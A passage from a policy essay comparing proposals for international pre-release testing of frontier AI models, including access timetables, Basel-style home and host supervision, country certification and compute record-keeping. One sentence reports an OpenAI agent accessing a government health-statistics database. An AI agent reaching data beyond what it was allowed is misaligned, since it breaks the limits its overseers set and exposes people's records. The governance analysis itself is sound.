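Nobody prominent in the AI debate has asked for full reliance. Hurel and colleagues want the European, British and American access rules to be compatible, so that evaluators working across borders do not face contradictory requirements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Security Council in September for common standards for measuring capabilities (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). The Paris Call leaves room for full reliance, because its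 signatories promise to comply with safety standards "established or recognized" by national authorities. Canada, for example, could recognise British standards and tests instead of building its own.

Relying on another country's tests would suit small countries, which could get some assurance without hiring a hundred testers. Developers would give fewer outsiders access to unreleased models, and the country that does most of the testing would gain influence over other countries' standards.

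Secrecy is a serious obstacle because a government has to be able to judge a report before relying on it. Being told only that a model fell below a classified American threshold would not be enough, but full reports are risky to share. Hurel and colleagues rate the danger of accidentally exposing evaluation data as high. A reasonable compromise would be a short standard report listing the kinds of tests, the version of the model, the depth and length of access, and whether the model crossed an agreed threshold. Officials with security clearance could read the full report.

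When governments all rely on one tester, its mistakes affect all of them. European regulators relied on much of the American regulator's work when they approved Boeing's 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, they carried out their own review before letting the plane fly again. Governments that share testing should therefore keep the right to test for themselves and repeat some of the tests as a check. They should also decide in advance which institute leads, or a developer could choose the least demanding one.

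### A fixed order of access

A timetable would address the dispute of autumn 2026 most directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Security Council that countries should cooperate on systems that let states assess frontier capabilities. He did not set out an order of access, but an agreement could do so along these lines:

1. On day 1, the developer gives American testers access to the model.
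2. On day 8, the British institute and other agreed testers get access to the same version, unless the United States has objected in writing and given a reason.
3. By day 35, all the testers exchange a summary of their findings. If one of them finds a severe danger earlier, it tells the others within 48 hours.
4. The developer does not release the model to anyone outside the company before day 36.

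The allied testers would have about 20 business days, the period the EU's code of practice suggests. American agencies would still start a week earlier, and British testers would have their results before the first customers got the model.

The host state would have no role in the tests but could receive the summary. Countries without testers could receive it too, and they also need it. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

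The most useful part of the timetable is the default on day 8. In the autumn, the White House could delay the British institute with a request that had no published end date. To delay a test under the timetable, officials would have to object formally to each model and explain why. That would make delay more awkward, but they could still classify the findings or put private pressure on the company.

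A developer could not avoid this timetable by moving the training run to another country, because the timetable starts from the planned release. The agreement would need a second trigger for models kept for internal use, perhaps a result above an agreed threshold in the developer's own tests.

### Home and host supervisors

Bank supervisors faced a similar problem in the 1970s. The authority in a bank's home country could see the whole company but little of what its foreign offices did, while the authority in a host country could see only the local office. In June 1974, German authorities closed a bank called Herstatt while it was still morning in New York. Other banks had already paid it German marks and never received the dollars they were owed in return.

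Central banks of the leading economies responded by setting up the Basel Committee, which agreed a set of principles in 1975 known as the Basel Concordat. Its main rule was that no foreign banking office should escape supervision. The authority in the bank's home country was mainly responsible for checking that a foreign branch could cover its losses, because a branch is legally part of its parent. The host country's authority was mainly responsible for checking this for a subsidiary, which is a separate company. The host also took the lead on checking that branches and subsidiaries had enough cash for their day-to-day payments. The Concordat was not a treaty, and no court could enforce it.

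Its later history is mostly one of failures and repairs:

- **Banco Ambrosiano, 1982.** The Italian bank had borrowed heavily through a holding company in Luxembourg. Luxembourg did not supervise the holding company as a bank, and Italy would not stand behind its debts. A revised Concordat in 1983 called on home authorities to supervise a banking group as a whole, and on hosts to restrict banks whose home supervision was inadequate.
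- **BCCI, 1991.** The Bank of Credit and Commerce International had its main companies in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands but ran much of its business from London. No single authority could see the whole group, which hid an enormous fraud. New standards in 1992 required a capable home supervisor for every international bank, and consent from both home and host before a bank opened a foreign office.
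- **Landsbanki, 2008.** This Icelandic bank took online deposits from hundreds of thousands of people in Britain and the Netherlands. Iceland was responsible for supervising it but was far too small to cope when it failed.

If OpenAI trained a model in Abu Dhabi, the United States would be responsible for testing it, including before major internal use. The UAE would oversee site security, keep records of large training runs and tell the United States when one began. Britain and the EU would receive a summary and could refuse the model if they thought the American testing was inadequate. This arrangement would give each government the work it is best placed to do and include the UAE when governments pass on warnings.

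Past failures in bank supervision show what testing agreements should cover. A developer could train through a Gulf subsidiary that neither government held responsible for the model, much as Banco Ambrosiano used its Luxembourg company. The home state's oversight should therefore extend to the whole corporate group. A lab with its legal seat, staff and training in three different countries could escape effective oversight, as BCCI did, unless the governments agreed on one home supervisor. Iceland's bank supervisor was too small for the banks it oversaw, and the United States would have a similar problem despite its size, because its testing centre is too small to oversee most of the world's frontier models.

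Banking offers only a partial answer to secrecy. Supervisors exchange confidential information about banks, but they seldom have to share state secrets with one another. A home supervisor can also have reasons to stay silent about a failing bank, since a warning might start a run on it. The power to refuse entry gives foreign authorities some protection. Britain would lose a lot by refusing a leading American model alone, so the power would carry more weight if several market states used it together.

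### Certifying whole jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and co-authors, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries instead of companies. A country would be certified if its rules and enforcement met agreed minimum standards. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries inputs such as advanced chips.

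If OpenAI trained a model in Abu Dhabi, the UAE would need to show that its rules for training runs met the standard to be certified. If it lost its certificate, foreign markets could close to models trained there, so developers would have good reason to avoid a lenient host. A certified host would attract developers more easily, and countries where the models are sold would not have to examine every model themselves.

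Trager and co-authors drew on existing bodies that check how well governments enforce shared standards, including the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The UAE's case suggests that pressure from such bodies can work in the Gulf. The task force put the UAE on its list of countries under increased monitoring in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after the country had strengthened its enforcement.

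Secrecy is also less of an obstacle to certification than to the other proposals, because inspectors examine a country's testing system and do not need the results for each model. For the same reason, certification does little to prevent one country from having exclusive early knowledge of a model. A country could run an excellent testing system and tell nobody else what it had found, unless the standard required sharing.

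The biggest difficulty is that if the standard included compulsory tests, the United States would fail it under its current law. Members would then have to ban American AI or make an exception that ruined the scheme. The import ban would also be hard to enforce. A German customs officer, for example, cannot tell from a car part whether its designer used a model from an uncertified country.

### Cloud operators as record-keepers and verifiers

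Lennart Heim and co-authors proposed in 2024 that companies supplying computing power should help governments regulate AI developers. As *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* summarises the plan, these companies would keep records, verify what developers report about their use of computing power, and help enforce the rules.

Suppose a developer told the AI Office that it had used 8 × 10^24 operations to train a model in Abu Dhabi, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the data center operator's records showed 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 30 days, the total could be about 2 × 10^25, or twice the threshold. The AI Office could then ask the developer to explain the difference, which might have an innocent cause, such as failed runs or a second model.

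An agreement between governments would have to let the operator send those records abroad. The home and market states would then learn about large training runs early, and the host would gain influence because the records come from its territory. The United States could start with American operators but would need the host's cooperation to include a local one such as G42.

Secrecy is a smaller problem here because the records contain no test results, but this also means nobody can tell from them whether a model is dangerous. In a lenient country, an operator might keep poor records or avoid awkward questions about a big customer. A developer that ran its own data centre would be checking itself.

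### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Classified results | Home state wants to know first and alone | Developer moves to a lenient host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing duties in chip agreements | Needs a separate agreement on sharing | Weak; may strengthen the chip supplier's lead | Good if every chip agreement has the same terms |
| Accepting another institute's results | Poor without a standard summary | Weak; partners depend on the main tester | Good if the lead tester is fixed in advance |
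| Fixed order of access | Fair; summaries can be shared | Best of the six, if the deadline holds | Good for planned releases, poor for internal models |
| Home and host supervisors | Fair, with rules on confidentiality | Fair if market states are willing to refuse a model | Good if the home state covers the whole group |
| Certification of countries | Good; inspectors check the system | Weak unless sharing is part of the standard | Good if enough large markets join |
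| Cloud operators as record-keepers | Good; no test results needed | Weak; shows that a run exists, not its danger | Depends on the host and the operator's nationality |

Several of these agreements would work well together. Governments could learn of a training run from operators' records, the home state could lead the tests, and other governments could see the model and the results on a set timetable. Certification is more ambitious and would probably have to wait until the United States had its own testing law.

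### Voluntary cooperation or binding duties

Supporters of voluntary cooperation can point to its speed. The American institute signed its first testing agreements within a year of its creation, whereas the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not enforce its rules on frontier models until August 2026. Voluntary arrangements are easier to change when testing methods improve, and they may be the only kind the Trump administration would join. The autumn dispute also ended within weeks, without a treaty or a court.

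The opposing view is that voluntary access is least reliable when a model is unusually good at hacking, because the home state then has the strongest motive to keep the model to itself, just when other countries most need a warning. Guterres similarly warned that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). A promise to share test results has the same weaknesses.

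A treaty would not remove the danger, because governments usually insist on national security exceptions and can withdraw. The banking experience suggests a more practical approach, in which governments make a voluntary agreement and each puts its own part into domestic law. After BCCI, the US Congress passed a law in 1991 that generally let a foreign bank open an American branch only if its home authority supervised the whole group properly. Foreign governments did not have to sign anything, but their banks had a strong reason to want good supervision at home.

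The EU is best placed to try this with frontier models. The AI Office could announce that it would normally accept a summary from a trusted home institute that had tested the model for at least 20 business days, and that it would prioritise its own evaluation of any model without such a summary. It could do this under its existing powers once a model was on the European market. An American developer would then have a commercial reason to ask the US government to share the test results, wherever the developer had trained the model.
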